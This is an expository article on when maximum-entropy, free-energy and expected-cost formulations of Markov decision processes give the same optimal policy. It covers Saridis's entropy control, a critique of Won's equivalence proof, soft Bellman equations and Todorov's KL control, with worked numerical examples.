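# Maximum-entropy and expected-cost formulations of Markov decision processes, and when their optimal policies coincide

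## Two ways to choose a policy

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. At each step, a decision-maker sees the state of a system, picks an action and incurs a cost. The system then moves at random to the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Engineers use the model for robots and sensor networks, and manufacturers use it to decide when to replace a machine. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the lowest expected total cost.

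The decision-maker can instead fix an acceptable level of expected cost and choose the most random policy that attains it. The control theorist George Saridis recast optimal control as an entropy problem in 1988, and *Reward Shaping via Diffusion Process in Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, 2023) presented the two approaches as alternative formulations of one problem. This seems odd at first, because the policy with the lowest expected cost may be deterministic.

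### The cheapest policy

Suppose the process runs for a fixed number of steps T, its horizon. Taking action a in state s at step t costs cₜ(s, a). The expected cost of a policy π is

J(π) = E[ c₁(S₁, A₁) + … + c_T(S_T, A_T) ],

where the average runs over the random transitions and over any randomness in the policy itself. The minimum expected cost, V*, is the lowest value of J that any policy attains.

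Aditya Mahajan's course notes, *MDPs, Markov policies, dynamic programming, comparison principle, principle of irrelevant information*, give a small example. A system sits at one of five positions, from −2 to 2. Without intervention, it moves one place left or right with equal probability, except that at either end it stays put half the time. The controller can push it towards the middle, which from position 1 raises the chance of reaching 0 from 1/2 to 3/4. Each step costs the square of the position, plus a charge p if the controller pushes. The controller must therefore weigh the cost of pushing now against the risk of higher costs later if the system moves away from 0.

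Backward dynamic programming finds the cheapest policy by starting from the end. Write Vₜ*(s) for the lowest expected cost still to come from state s at step t, and set it to zero after the last step. Then work back one step at a time, computing

Qₜ(s, a) = cₜ(s, a) + E[ Vₜ₊₁*(next state) ] and Vₜ*(s) = the smallest Qₜ(s, a) over the actions a,

and record which action gave the minimum. With p = 1, pushing on the last step is a waste, so the costs to come are just the squares: 4, 1, 0, 1, 4. One step earlier, at position 1, drifting costs 1 + ½·0 + ½·4 = 3 and pushing costs 2 + ¾·0 + ¼·4, which is also 3. A step before that the tie breaks, and pushing wins by 4.375 to 4.75.

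This procedure is enough for two reasons. First, the controller loses nothing by choosing actions based only on the current state and time. Second, no such policy has a cost-to-go below Vₜ*(s), and a policy attains this bound at every state and time exactly when it puts all its probability on minimising actions.

The procedure returns one action per state and time, so the policy it finds is deterministic. The textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* explains why no random policy does better. If a fair coin tossed at the start decides which of two policies to follow, the expected cost is the average of their expected costs, which cannot be lower than the smaller of the two. Every random policy is equivalent to drawing a deterministic policy at random before the process begins, so at least one of those deterministic policies does as well as the random one. *Formally Verified Solution Methods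 for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) includes a formally verified version of the finite-horizon result. Randomness is therefore never necessary for reaching V*, though it can be harmless. At the tie above, the controller can push with any probability and the expected cost is still 3.

### Why anyone would want a random policy

If a deterministic policy is always good enough, the case for randomness has to rest on something that J leaves out.

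A policy can also be chosen for its unpredictability. A patrol that takes the lowest-cost route every night is easy to anticipate. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) gives algorithms for finding the policy that maximizes the entropy of an MDP's behaviour. Increasing entropy usually means giving up some reward. *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) reports that, in a 16-step grid-world experiment, the largest entropy found fell as the required reward rose.

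Exploration matters in reinforcement learning because the decision-maker does not know the costs or transition probabilities and has to learn them by trial. A learner that always takes the action that looks best may never find out that another is better. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives exploration and smoother control as reasons for adding an entropy bonus to the objective. Srivastava and Salapaka (2020), in *Parameterized MDPs and Reinforcement Learning Problems*, report that their entropy-maximising algorithms converged up to 1.5 times as fast as standard ones, including when the observed costs were noisy.

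Their noisy-cost experiments also bear on robustness, a motive with theoretical support. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) cites a proof that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning solves certain problems in which the rewards and dynamics may differ from those in the model.

The last motive is limited information. A controller needs information about a state to respond to it, and getting that information may take considerable resources. Kumar takes the idea from physics, citing Rolf Landauer's calculation that erasing one bit of stored information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 zeptojoules. That energy is tiny, but the principle also applies to sensors and communication links. If each bit of information about the state takes resources to obtain, it can be better to react to the state less precisely.

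### Measuring randomness and information

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, and the entropy H(X) of a random quantity X is its average surprise, the sum of p log₂(1/p) over the possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. *CS5275 Lecture 8* (Scarlett, 2025) proves that the entropy of n possible outcomes is at most log₂ n, and that only the uniform distribution reaches this maximum. Entropy can also be measured in nats by using natural logarithms, which gives a fair coin 0.693 nats.

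A maximum-entropy formulation of an MDP can use either policy entropy or path entropy. Policy entropy is the expected sum of the entropies of the action choices along a run. Path entropy is the entropy of the whole sequence of states and actions, so it also counts randomness in the transitions. In Mahajan's example, a controller that always pushes at position 1 contributes no policy entropy there, but the next position is still uncertain, with an entropy of 0.811 bits. Maximising path entropy therefore gives a decision-maker a reason to steer towards noisy parts of the system that maximising policy entropy does not.

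Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes. It is the average under P of log₂(P/Q), and it is zero only when the two agree. If P is the nine-in-ten coin and Q is the fair coin, it is 0.531 bits. Swapping them gives 0.737 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The divergence of any distribution from the uniform one over n outcomes is log₂ n minus the distribution's entropy, which for the nine-in-ten coin is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531. Maximising the entropy of a choice therefore means staying as close as possible to a uniform choice. Many authors start from some other default behaviour, called a prior, and penalise divergence from that.

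Mutual information measures how much one random quantity, X, reveals about another, Y. It is the entropy of Y minus the average entropy that remains once X is known: I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X). For example, suppose a state X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an action Y matches it 90% of the time. The action is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is 1 bit. Knowing the state reduces this to 0.469 bits, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits.

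A policy with low mutual information between states and actions can have low or high entropy. A controller that always takes the same action has zero mutual information and zero policy entropy. One that ignores the state and chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin also has zero mutual information, but its policy entropy is one bit per step. A penalty on mutual information therefore discourages reacting to the state but does not by itself encourage randomness.

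### Three programs

With H(π) standing for whichever entropy the decision-maker has chosen, the formulations are:

- **Program A:** minimise J(π).
- **Program B:** maximise H(π) subject to J(π) = K.
- **Program C:** minimise J(π) − τ H(π).

Program A needs only the MDP. Program B also needs a performance target K, and its answer depends heavily on how far K is above V*. Program C needs a temperature τ > 0, which sets the weight of entropy relative to cost.

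Srivastava and Salapaka pose program B with path entropy, for a process that runs until it reaches a cost-free final state. They object that policy entropy leaves exploration biased between paths. Sun (2021), in *Note on Maximum Entropy RL and Soft Value Iteration*, poses program C with policy entropy, a finite horizon and τ = 1. In *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025), the second term is a KL divergence from a prior, again weighted by a temperature. Some learning systems instead fix a target for the entropy and automatically adjust the temperature to keep the entropy near it, as *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) describes.

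The Lagrange multiplier links programs B and C. It is the rate at which the best value of the objective changes as the constraint moves. The tutorial *Optimization with an equality constraint* gives about the simplest case, maximising x² subject to x = c. The best value is c², and the multiplier is its derivative, 2c. At c = 3 the multiplier is 6, so moving the constraint by 0.01, to 3.01, raises the best value by about 0.06, from 9 to about 9.06.

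In program B, the multiplier is the extra entropy available per unit of extra expected cost. Consider a single decision between a free action and one that costs 1. With a target of K = 0.1, the decision-maker takes the costly action a tenth of the time, which gives 0.325 nats of entropy. Raising the target to 0.11 adds about 0.021 nats. The exact rate at K = 0.1 is ln 9, or about 2.2 nats per unit of cost. The temperature is the inverse of this rate, about 0.455 units of cost per nat. In program C, the decision-maker fixes the temperature in advance and accepts whatever expected cost results.

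τ is measured in units of cost per unit of entropy, so someone who switches from dollars to cents has to multiply τ by 100 to keep the same policy. Ying and Zhu (2020), in *A note on optimization formulations of Markov decision processes*, set the weight to 1 throughout and rescale the rewards instead. As τ goes to zero, the entropy term vanishes and the equations reduce to those of ordinary dynamic programming, so program A is the limiting case of program C.

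The minimum value of program C is called the free energy, a term borrowed from physics. It generally differs from V*, even when one policy solves both programs. If two actions each cost 1 and τ = 1, every policy has an expected cost of 1, so V* = 1. The best policy for program C chooses each action with probability 1/2, and the free energy is 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.307. Sun writes V* for the minimum that includes the entropy term, a common notation that makes the two easy to confuse.

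### What "equivalent" can mean

The question is when a policy that solves one of these programs also solves another. Some of the many equivalence claims in the literature are instead about different ways to solve a single program. Ying and Zhu, for instance, show that solving the Bellman equation (the recursion behind dynamic programming) is equivalent to solving a certain linear program. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes two families of learning algorithms as equivalent once the objective includes entropy. Claims that compare the programs themselves come in three kinds.

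The strongest claim is that the two programs have the same optimal policy. It is also the easiest to test, by solving both programs and comparing their policies. In the one-step example, program A always takes the zero-cost action, whereas program B with K = 0.1 takes the costly one a tenth of the time, so the claim fails at that target. Kumar makes the claim only for the target K = V*.

**Same family of policies.** Each target K has a matching temperature τ at which programs B and C give the same policy. In the example, K = 0.1 matches τ = 0.455. Srivastava and Salapaka rely on such a correspondence in their algorithm. They start at a high temperature, where the policy is almost pure exploration, and lower it in stages. As the temperature falls, the expected cost falls and the policy converges to a deterministic one. Such a correspondence can hold at every temperature even if every policy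 in the family has an expected cost above V*.

**Same problem after a change of cost.** Policy entropy is the expected sum of −ln π(a | s), so Sun can rewrite program C, at τ = 1, as minimising an expected cost in which each step costs c(s, a) + ln π(a | s). This resembles program A with a new cost function, except that the new cost depends on the policy, which the cost in an ordinary MDP never does. The robustness result similarly makes the maximum-entropy policy the solution of a problem with altered rewards and dynamics. In both cases the policy is optimal for costs or dynamics other than the original ones, and its expected cost under the original MDP may still be well above V*.

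## 1985 to 1992: optimal control restated as an entropy problem

George Saridis based his entropy formulation of control on the principle of maximum entropy, a rule for assigning probabilities that the physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced in 1957. According to Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Jaynes saw that the entropy in Claude Shannon's work on information and the entropy of statistical mechanics follow from the same logic. The principle applies when someone knows a few facts about an uncertain quantity but not enough to fix its distribution. The person should then use the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the facts, because any other choice assumes information they do not have.

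*Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) gives the example of an impurity atom that can occupy any of n sites in a crystal. X-ray experiments show that cos(kx), where x is the atom's position, averages 0.3. The maximum-entropy distribution gives each site a probability proportional to exp(0.63 cos(kx)), which makes the most favoured sites about 3.5 times as likely as the least favoured.

The exponential form comes from the constraint on the average. Suppose outcome i has cost vᵢ and the average cost must equal K. The task is to maximise −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ subject to Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ pᵢvᵢ = K. Attach a multiplier to each constraint, set the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero, and the result is ln pᵢ = −λ − μvᵢ, or

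pᵢ = exp(−λ − μvᵢ), where λ = ln Σ exp(−μvᵢ).

The value of μ is the one that makes the average cost equal K. To check that p maximizes entropy, take any other distribution q with the same average cost. Its entropy is λ + μK minus the KL divergence of q from p. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so only p attains the maximum entropy, λ + μK.

### A distribution over control laws

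Saridis presented the idea of restating optimal control as an entropy problem in a conference paper, *Control performance as an entropy* (Saridis, 1984), and published a journal version in 1985. The best-known statement of the idea is *Entropy formulation of optimal and adaptive control* (Saridis, 1988). A control law u corresponds to a deterministic policy in an MDP.

An appendix by Kumar retraces the derivation for a system without noise, in which each law u has a definite cost V(u). The designer wants a cost of K, which can be anything from the minimum upwards, and does not know which admissible law to select. Saridis represents this uncertainty by a probability density p(u) over the admissible laws and requires the average of V under p to equal K. Jaynes's principle then gives

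p(u) = exp(−λ − μV(u)), with entropy H = λ + μE[V].

Three control laws with costs of 1, 2 and 3 are enough to show how this behaves:

| Target K | μ | Probabilities of the laws costing 1, 2 and 3 | Maximal entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.38 | 0.908, 0.084, 0.008 | 0.334 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.616, 0.268, 0.116 | 0.901 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.099 |
| 2.5 | −0.83 | 0.116, 0.268, 0.616 | 0.901 |
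| 2.9 | −2.38 | 0.008, 0.084, 0.908 | 0.334 |

No distribution has an average cost below 1. The only distribution with an average cost of 1 puts all its probability on the lowest-cost law, and the exponential formula gives this distribution only in the limit as μ goes to infinity. Saridis's range for K includes K = 1.

Jaynes's principle is an odd fit here. In the crystal example, the average is a measurement and the atom's position is unknown. Here, the designer imposes K as a requirement, and a designer who can write down V(u) for every law already has enough information to identify the law with the lowest V(u). The "uncertainty" is therefore better understood as a modelling device than as anyone's state of knowledge.

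Up to this point the problem is program B with an unusual entropy. The designer draws one law before the process starts and follows it to the end, so the entropy includes choices for states that the system may never visit. In a single step of Mahajan's example, with five positions and two actions, there are 32 laws, and a uniform draw among them has 5 bits of entropy. But the system occupies only one position, and the action it takes there has 1 bit. Policy entropy, which later authors attached to each decision along a run, counts only that 1 bit.

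Saridis then adds a second step, which program B lacks, by choosing the control law that minimises the maximal entropy. Kumar calls this a max-min problem, since the density is chosen to maximise entropy and the control law to minimise it. The exponential density is a worst case because it has the greatest uncertainty compatible with the target.

Entropy is a single number for the whole distribution, so averaging over u leaves no u to minimise over. Saridis, in *Architectures for Intelligent Machines*, gets round this by writing the entropy "for a particular control action" as λ + μV(u). But that quantity is −ln p(u), the surprise of drawing u, and entropy is its average. Minimising the surprise means finding the most probable law, which is the lowest-cost law whenever μ is positive. This is correct, but it follows directly from the fact that exp(−μV) falls as V rises. Minimising the surprise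 also leaves the distribution unchanged, so at K = 1.5 the designer still draws the lowest-cost law only 62% of the time, and the expected cost is still 1.5.

### The theorem and its proof

In *Cost Distribution Shaping* (2004), Won stated as a theorem that, for systems with random disturbances and noisy measurements, a control law minimises the expected cost if and only if it minimises the entropy H(u), where p is the maximum-entropy density. Won's proof closely follows Saridis's, and several of its steps fail.

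The formulation starts from H = λ + μE[V] and treats minimising H as equivalent to minimising E[V]. The two would be equivalent if λ and μ were constants, but both change with K. For the three laws, lowering K from 1.5 to 1.1 raises μK from 1.25 to 2.61, and the entropy falls only because λ drops by more, from −0.35 to −2.28. The physical analogy behind the formulation has the same gap. Valavanis (2018), in *Entropy as a Unified Measure to Evaluate Autonomous Functionality of Hierarchical Systems*, compares a controller to a gas at constant temperature and sets the controller's entropy equal to a performance integral divided by temperature. The entropy of a gas is its average energy minus its free energy, all divided by temperature. The analogy omits the free energy, which corresponds to λ.

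Next, the proof replaces the minimum of ∫ V p with the integral of the minimum of V p. This is valid when there is a separate choice to make at each point of integration. Here u is the variable of integration, so there is nothing left to choose. This is hard to see from the notation, because Won and Saridis both integrate over the set of controls but write dx, as if the variable were the state. If the integral ran over states, the designer could choose an action at each one, but p would then no longer describe uncertainty about laws. Kumar integrates over u alone, and Valavanis over both laws and initial states.

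To minimise V p at a point, Won differentiates it with respect to u. Since p also depends on V, the result is

(1 − μV) · (∂V/∂u) · p = 0.

Won cancels the first factor and concludes that ∂V/∂u = 0, so that V is at its minimum. A zero derivative could equally mark a maximum. Cancelling the factor is a bigger problem, because the factor is zero for any law whose cost is 1/μ and changes sign at that cost. Won assumes that a constant differs from 1, but this does not rule out such a law. Above a cost of 1/μ, V p decreases as V increases. In the example with K = 1.5, 1/μ is 1.20 and the three values of V p are 0.616, 0.535 and 0.349, so minimising V p selects the law with the highest cost.

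The converse half of the proof assumes that the interchange is valid. It then replaces the largest value of p by the smallest, citing the rule that a maximum is minus a minimum. The correct rule is that the maximum of p is minus the minimum of −p. Finally, it treats the product of two minima as the minimum of the product. With the same three laws, the smallest probability is 0.116, which belongs to the law with the highest cost, and the smallest cost is 1. Their product is 0.116, but no single law has a V p that low.

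### Densities on a space of functions

The integral of −p ln p over all control laws also has no definite meaning without a reference measure. The density p is probability per unit of length, area or volume, but control laws are functions, and an infinite-dimensional space of functions has no ordinary volume that treats every location alike.

If a designer considers only laws with a few adjustable parameters, the integral makes sense, but its value still depends on how the laws are parameterised. Suppose a controller has one gain k between 1 and 2, and there is no constraint on cost. Maximising entropy over k gives a uniform distribution, so k is below 1.5 with probability 1/2. Another designer with the same information describes the same controllers by their time constant, 1/k, which lies between 1/2 and 1. Maximising entropy over the time constant gives a uniform distribution over 1/k instead,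 so k is below 1.5 with probability 2/3.

Jaynes acknowledged in 1968 that the results for continuous quantities "lack invariance under a change of parameter" and that a further principle is needed. He looked for one in the symmetries of each problem. Valavanis lists invariance to transformations as a major advantage of entropy. This invariance holds for relabelling a finite set of outcomes, but not for the differential entropy in Saridis's formulation.

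One remedy is to minimise the KL divergence from a prior distribution q over control laws, because KL divergence does not depend on the coordinates. The solution becomes p(u) proportional to q(u) exp(−μV(u)), and the designer has to justify q. A finite MDP avoids the difficulty because it has finitely many deterministic policies, so the entropy is an ordinary sum. Mahajan's example has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 deterministic policies over three steps.

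### Minimising over the target

The equivalence can be rescued by minimising over K instead of u. Write H*(K) for the maximal entropy at target K, here the entropy over control laws. Since μ is the Lagrange multiplier on cost, it is the rate at which H* changes with the target:

dH*/dK = μ.

Wherever μ is positive, maximal entropy rises with the target K, so a designer who wants to reduce the entropy has to lower K. The lowest K can go is V*, where all the probability is on the lowest-cost law, or spread evenly over the lowest-cost laws if several tie.

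The condition on μ is needed because minimum entropy alone does not distinguish the best law from the worst. In the table, μ is positive only for K below 2, the plain average of the three costs. Above 2 the entropy falls again, reaching zero at K = 3, where the designer is certain to pick the worst law.

When costs have no upper limit, μ can be positive at every target K above the minimum V*. For a single gain k with V = V* + (k − k*)², where k* is the best gain, the maximum-entropy density is a normal distribution centred on k* with variance K − V*, and μ is 1/(2(K − V*)). Its entropy is ½ ln(2πe(K − V*)), which is 1.42 nats when K is 1 above V* and −0.88 nats when K is 0.01 above it. The entropy goes to minus infinity as K approaches V*. No density attains the minimum, so the optimal law is reached only in the limit.

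On this reading, the result is true but fairly limited. Saridis's first step adds randomness, and his second removes it by searching for the lowest attainable expected cost, which is program A. This does not make the two policies agree at a target K above V*, where the entropy-maximising designer still chooses control laws at random and incurs an average cost of K.

The argument also applies to criteria other than expected cost. Won's theorem covers any moment of the cost, such as the average of its square, and Won repeats the construction for the average of an exponential of the cost. These criteria can favour different laws. Suppose one law always costs 3, while another costs 0 or 5 with equal probability. The second has the lower mean, 2.5, but the first has the lower mean square, 9 against 12.5. Each law is the "minimum-entropy" choice for the density built from the criterion on which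 it scores lower. This generality suits Won's purpose, which was to shape the whole distribution of costs, for instance for a manufacturer who wants little variation in quality. But it weakens the theorem as support for a link between entropy and expected cost in particular, because the same construction works for any number that one can attach to a control law.

### Noise and unknown parameters

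Saridis extended the formulation to a controller that sees only a noisy observation y of the state. In Kumar's restatement, the entropy splits as

H(u) = H(u | y) + H(y) − H(y | u).

For the first term, Saridis uses an exponential density like the earlier one, with the cost averaged over the initial state and the noise. For the second, he uses a density that falls exponentially with the squared observation error. The first term then belongs to control and the second to estimation. The third term is the equivocation, Shannon's word for the uncertainty that remains about one quantity when another is known.

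Unknown parameters θ get similar treatment. The 1988 paper divides the entropy for adaptive control into a term for optimal control with the parameters given, a term for identifying them, and an equivocation. With noisy observations as well, the decomposition becomes

H(u) = H(u | y, θ) + H(y | θ) + H(θ) − H(y, θ | u).

(Kumar has H(y) on the left, apparently a slip.)

The equivocation was the part with a practical use. A controller that does not know its system's parameters may do well to act partly to learn them, as a driver might test the brakes on an icy road. Control theorists call this dual control, and the best dual controller is usually very hard to compute. Engineers often separate the tasks instead, first estimating the parameters and then applying the control law that would be optimal if the estimates were right. Saridis proposed using the equivocation to measure how good such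 a separated design is, or an upper bound on it when the exact value is too hard to calculate.

Tsai, Casiello and Loparo (1992), in *Discrete-time entropy formulation of optimal and adaptive control problems*, extended the formulation to discrete time, the setting of most MDPs. They too describe the selection of a control by the distribution that maximises total entropy, and they report the same equivalence with optimal control. Their decomposition has a term for the certainty-equivalent law (which treats estimates as true values), a term for the entropy of estimation, and an equivocation term for the information that the controller actively passes to the estimator. Moving to discrete time does not remove the dependence on coordinates unless the set of laws is also finite.

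These decompositions are more secure than the equivalence theorem because they are identities that hold for any joint distribution with well-defined entropies. They therefore hold for bad controllers as well as good ones. In the earlier example, where an action matches a two-valued state 90% of the time, the first formula gives 0.469 + 1 − 0.469 = 1 bit whether matching the state lowers or raises the expected cost. Converting an equivocation in bits into a loss in expected cost requires a further argument about the particular system.

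### One measure for a whole machine

This restatement does not make any control problem easier to solve. To write down p(u), the designer needs the cost of every admissible law, and finding the peak of p is the same search as finding the minimum of V. Saridis did not really claim otherwise, and wrote in a later essay, *Entropy as a Philosophy*, that after recasting optimal control as entropy minimisation "the known expressions were reproduced".

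Saridis divided an intelligent machine into three levels and wanted to measure them all in the same unit: one level plans tasks, one coordinates subsystems such as vision and motion, and one runs the hardware. Control engineers already had a cost function for the motion of a robot arm, but its units differed from those for the uncertainty of a plan or a camera measurement. In *On The Theory Of Intelligent Controls*, Saridis and Valavanis (1988) proposed entropy as the measure for all three levels, so that intelligent control would mean minimising total entropy. Rewriting the motion cost as an entropy was meant to put it on the same scale as the uncertainties.

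The NASA-funded report describes a machine built this way, a robotic transporter for space construction. Its planner combines primitive actions into sequences and selects the one with the lowest entropy. Its vision system can choose among algorithms that differ in error and running time, and it adds the entropy of the error in position and orientation to the entropy of the running time. Thirty years later, Valavanis (2018), in *The Entropy Based Approach to Modeling and Evaluating Autonomy and Intelligence*, still defended entropy as a single measure of autonomy, intelligence and precision.

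This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about computing power, since a common scale can be useful even if it speeds up no calculation. It is less clear that entropy is the right scale. For a normally distributed running time with standard deviation σ, the entropy is ln(σ√(2πe)). Measuring time in milliseconds instead of seconds adds 6.9 nats to the score of every vision algorithm, which is harmless because the ranking stays the same. But halving σ always lowers the score by 0.69 nats, as much as halving an independent error in one direction. The sum therefore fixes the trade-off between consistent timing and accuracy, regardless of which the task requires. A shorter *average* running time doesn't improve the score, because entropy depends on the spread and not the mean.

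Motion control adds another conversion rate, μ, which converts cost into nats. For the three laws in the table, an extra unit of cost counts for 0.83 nats at a target of 1.5 and 2.38 nats at a target of 1.1. The weight given to the arm's performance relative to the camera's therefore depends on the target K that the designer chose at the start.

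## 2006 to 2013: entropy attached to each decision

Saridis's density is defined over whole control laws, and the number of laws grows exponentially with the number of states and steps. The sum over laws also does not split into smaller sums, because the current action changes how much later choices matter.

Attaching the randomness to individual decisions removes this obstacle. Over three steps, Mahajan's example then becomes 15 small problems, one for each position and step. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Emanuel Todorov penalised a controller for changing the probabilities of the next state. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey maximised the entropy of each action to predict behaviour. Both papers derive a Bellman equation in which a smooth function replaces the minimum.

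### The soft Bellman equation

One can still solve Program C backwards from the last step, even though its term τ ln π(a | s) depends on the policy itself, because the choice at each state has an explicit solution.

Take a single decision first. Action a costs f(a), the decision-maker picks it with probability ρ(a), and w(a) is any positive weight. The free-energy inequality holds for every choice of ρ:

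Σ ρ(a) [ f(a) + τ ln(ρ(a)/w(a)) ] ≥ −τ ln Σ w(a) exp(−f(a)/τ).

To prove it, write Z for the sum inside the logarithm on the right, and let ρ*(a) = w(a) exp(−f(a)/τ)/Z. These numbers are positive and sum to 1, so they are probabilities. Taking logarithms gives f(a) = −τ ln Z − τ ln(ρ*(a)/w(a)). Substituting this into the left-hand side turns it into

−τ ln Z + τ KL(ρ ‖ ρ*).

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when ρ = ρ*, so ρ* is the unique minimiser and −τ ln Z is the minimum. Todorov later used this argument for controlled transitions. Ortega and Braun (2010) prove the same bound with Jensen's inequality in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*. The result comes from statistical physics. *Online Markov decision processes with Kullback-Leibler control cost* (2014) notes that exponential distributions there minimise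 an energy term plus an entropy term.

With every weight equal to 1, the left-hand side is expected cost minus τ times entropy, which is program C for one decision. For a finite horizon, the free energy Fₜ(s) is the lowest attainable value, from state s at step t, of the remaining expected cost minus τ times the remaining policy entropy. It is zero after the last step, and we find its earlier values by working backwards.

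1. Given Fₜ₊₁ for every state, compute Qₜ(s, a) = cₜ(s, a) + E[ Fₜ₊₁(next state) ]. This includes the entropy of later choices but not of the present one.
2. At each state, look for the probabilities ρ that minimise Σ ρ(a) [ Qₜ(s, a) + τ ln ρ(a) ].
3. Apply the inequality with f = Qₜ and w = 1.

The result is

Fₜ(s) = −τ ln Σ exp(−Qₜ(s, a)/τ) and πₜ(a | s) = exp(−Qₜ(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(−Qₜ(s, a′)/τ),

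where the sums run over the actions. The formula for Fₜ is the soft Bellman equation, and π is the soft-optimal policy. Sun derives both at τ = 1. The only change from ordinary dynamic programming is that a smoothed minimum replaces the minimum. With n actions, it lies below the smallest Q by at most τ ln n.

In Mahajan's example with p = 1 and τ = 1, a controller at position 1 on the last step pushes with probability 0.269, although pushing then is wasteful. The expected cost is 1.269 instead of 1, the entropy is 0.582 nats, and the free energy, which is the expected cost minus the entropy, is 0.687. One step earlier, pushing and drifting both have Q = 2.687, so the controller pushes with probability exactly 1/2. Ordinary dynamic programming left that choice open. At τ = 0.1 the probability of the wasteful push on the last step falls to about 0.00005, and it stays above zero at every positive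 temperature.

Rearranging the formula for the policy gives Qₜ(s, a) + τ ln πₜ(a | s) = Fₜ(s) for every action a. In a given state, an action's cost minus τ times its surprise, −ln πₜ(a | s), is therefore the same for all actions, so costlier actions have lower probability.

Ortega and Braun give a reason, based on three axioms, for using Shannon entropy as the bonus instead of another measure of spread. They treat a probable event as a desirable one and require its utility to be a real number, to add up over joint events (apart from a constant), and to rise with probability. Only a logarithm satisfies all three, so utility must equal α log P plus a constant, where α acts as a temperature. The premise that probable events are desirable suits an agent whose preferences are inferred from its behaviour, but it is less convincing when an engineer specifies the costs first, because those costs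 do not depend on what the controller is likely to do.

### Choosing the next state directly

In Todorov's model, the controller chooses transition probabilities directly instead of choosing named actions such as "push" and "drift". The system has passive dynamics p(x′ | x), the transition probabilities that apply when nobody intervenes. The controller can replace them with any probabilities u(x′ | x) that keep transitions impossible under p impossible. The cost of each step is the state cost c(x) plus τ times the KL divergence of u from p, with τ = 1 in Todorov's papers. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) points out that without a penalty for departing from p, the controller would simply jump to the lowest-cost state.

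*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates the trade-off with a coin toss. The passive coin is fair, heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. The optimal bias gives heads a probability of 0.27, with an expected cost of 0.269 and a divergence of 0.111, for a total of 0.380. Eliminating heads would reduce the expected cost to zero but raise the divergence to ln 2, or 0.693.

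For a sequence of steps, the free-energy inequality applies again, this time with the passive probabilities as weights and the free energy of the next state as the cost. It gives

u*(x′ | x) ∝ p(x′ | x) exp(−Fₜ₊₁(x′)/τ) and Fₜ(x) = c(x) − τ ln Σ p(x′ | x) exp(−Fₜ₊₁(x′)/τ).

Now define the desirability of a state as zₜ(x) = exp(−Fₜ(x)/τ). Dividing the second equation by −τ and exponentiating removes the logarithm:

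zₜ(x) = exp(−c(x)/τ) Σ p(x′ | x) zₜ₊₁(x′).

This equation is linear, so each backward step is a matrix multiplication and requires no minimisation. Todorov derives similar equations for other horizons, which are also linear except when future costs are discounted.

Mahajan's walk can serve as the passive dynamics, with the squared position as the state cost and τ = 1. On the last step, z is exp(−x²), which is 1 at position 0 and 0.018 at position 2. One step earlier, without control, a system at position 1 would move to 0 or 2 with equal probability. The optimal controller sends it to 0 with probability 1/(1 + 0.018), or 98.2%, and the free energy at position 1 is 1.675.

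Todorov describes the charge as a price that the controller promises for each possible next state. In this example, the charge is 0.675 if the system moves to 0 and −3.325 if it moves to 2. Adding the cost that follows, 0 or 4 respectively, gives a total of 0.675 in both cases.

Linearity has practical uses beyond speed. If a new final cost g satisfies exp(−g) = Σ wᵢ exp(−gᵢ) for final costs gᵢ whose solutions zᵢ are known, the new z is Σ wᵢzᵢ. Expanding the recursion to the end also shows that z(x) is the average of exp(−total state cost) over runs of the *uncontrolled* system, so simulations without control can estimate the optimal free energy. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports that researchers have recently used the framework to model biological decision-making.

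KL control also approximates program A. Todorov (2009) computed shortest paths through a map of 190,914 internet routers by assigning a cost of ρ to every step before the destination and using a random walk as the passive dynamics. Because the control costs are bounded, the free energy divided by ρ approaches the true path length as ρ grows. Raising ρ is equivalent to lowering the temperature, which is 1/ρ. At ρ = 40, rounding each value down to a whole number gave every path length exactly, and the method ran about five times faster than dynamic programming. If ρ is too high, exp(−ρ) becomes too small for the computer to distinguish from zero.

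### Randomness that the controller cannot alter

The 98.2% in the walk is unattainable in Mahajan's original problem, where a push from position 1 reaches 0 with probability 3/4 and no available action does better. KL control assumes that the controller can choose any probability and that the divergence determines the cost. Moving from 1/2 to 3/4 therefore costs 0.131 at τ = 1, regardless of what a push actually costs.

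Todorov (2006) proposed using linear problems to approximate ordinary ones. The method chooses passive dynamics and a state cost for each state so that every ordinary action has the same total cost as in the original problem. It then solves the linear problem and replaces each optimal set of probabilities with the nearest ordinary action. Todorov (2009) tested this on a machine with 100 levels of wear and ten levels of repair spending, over 50 steps. The resulting policy cost 0.9% more than the optimal one, while a random policy cost 64% more. Todorov had no theoretical bound on the error.

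Todorov also identified the deeper difficulty that the controls and the noise must be able to cause the same transitions. *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost* (Bušić and Meyn, 2018) illustrates this with a car climbing to a parking spot in wind and rain. The KL solution reshapes all the randomness in the model, so the driver's actions would "modify the weather".

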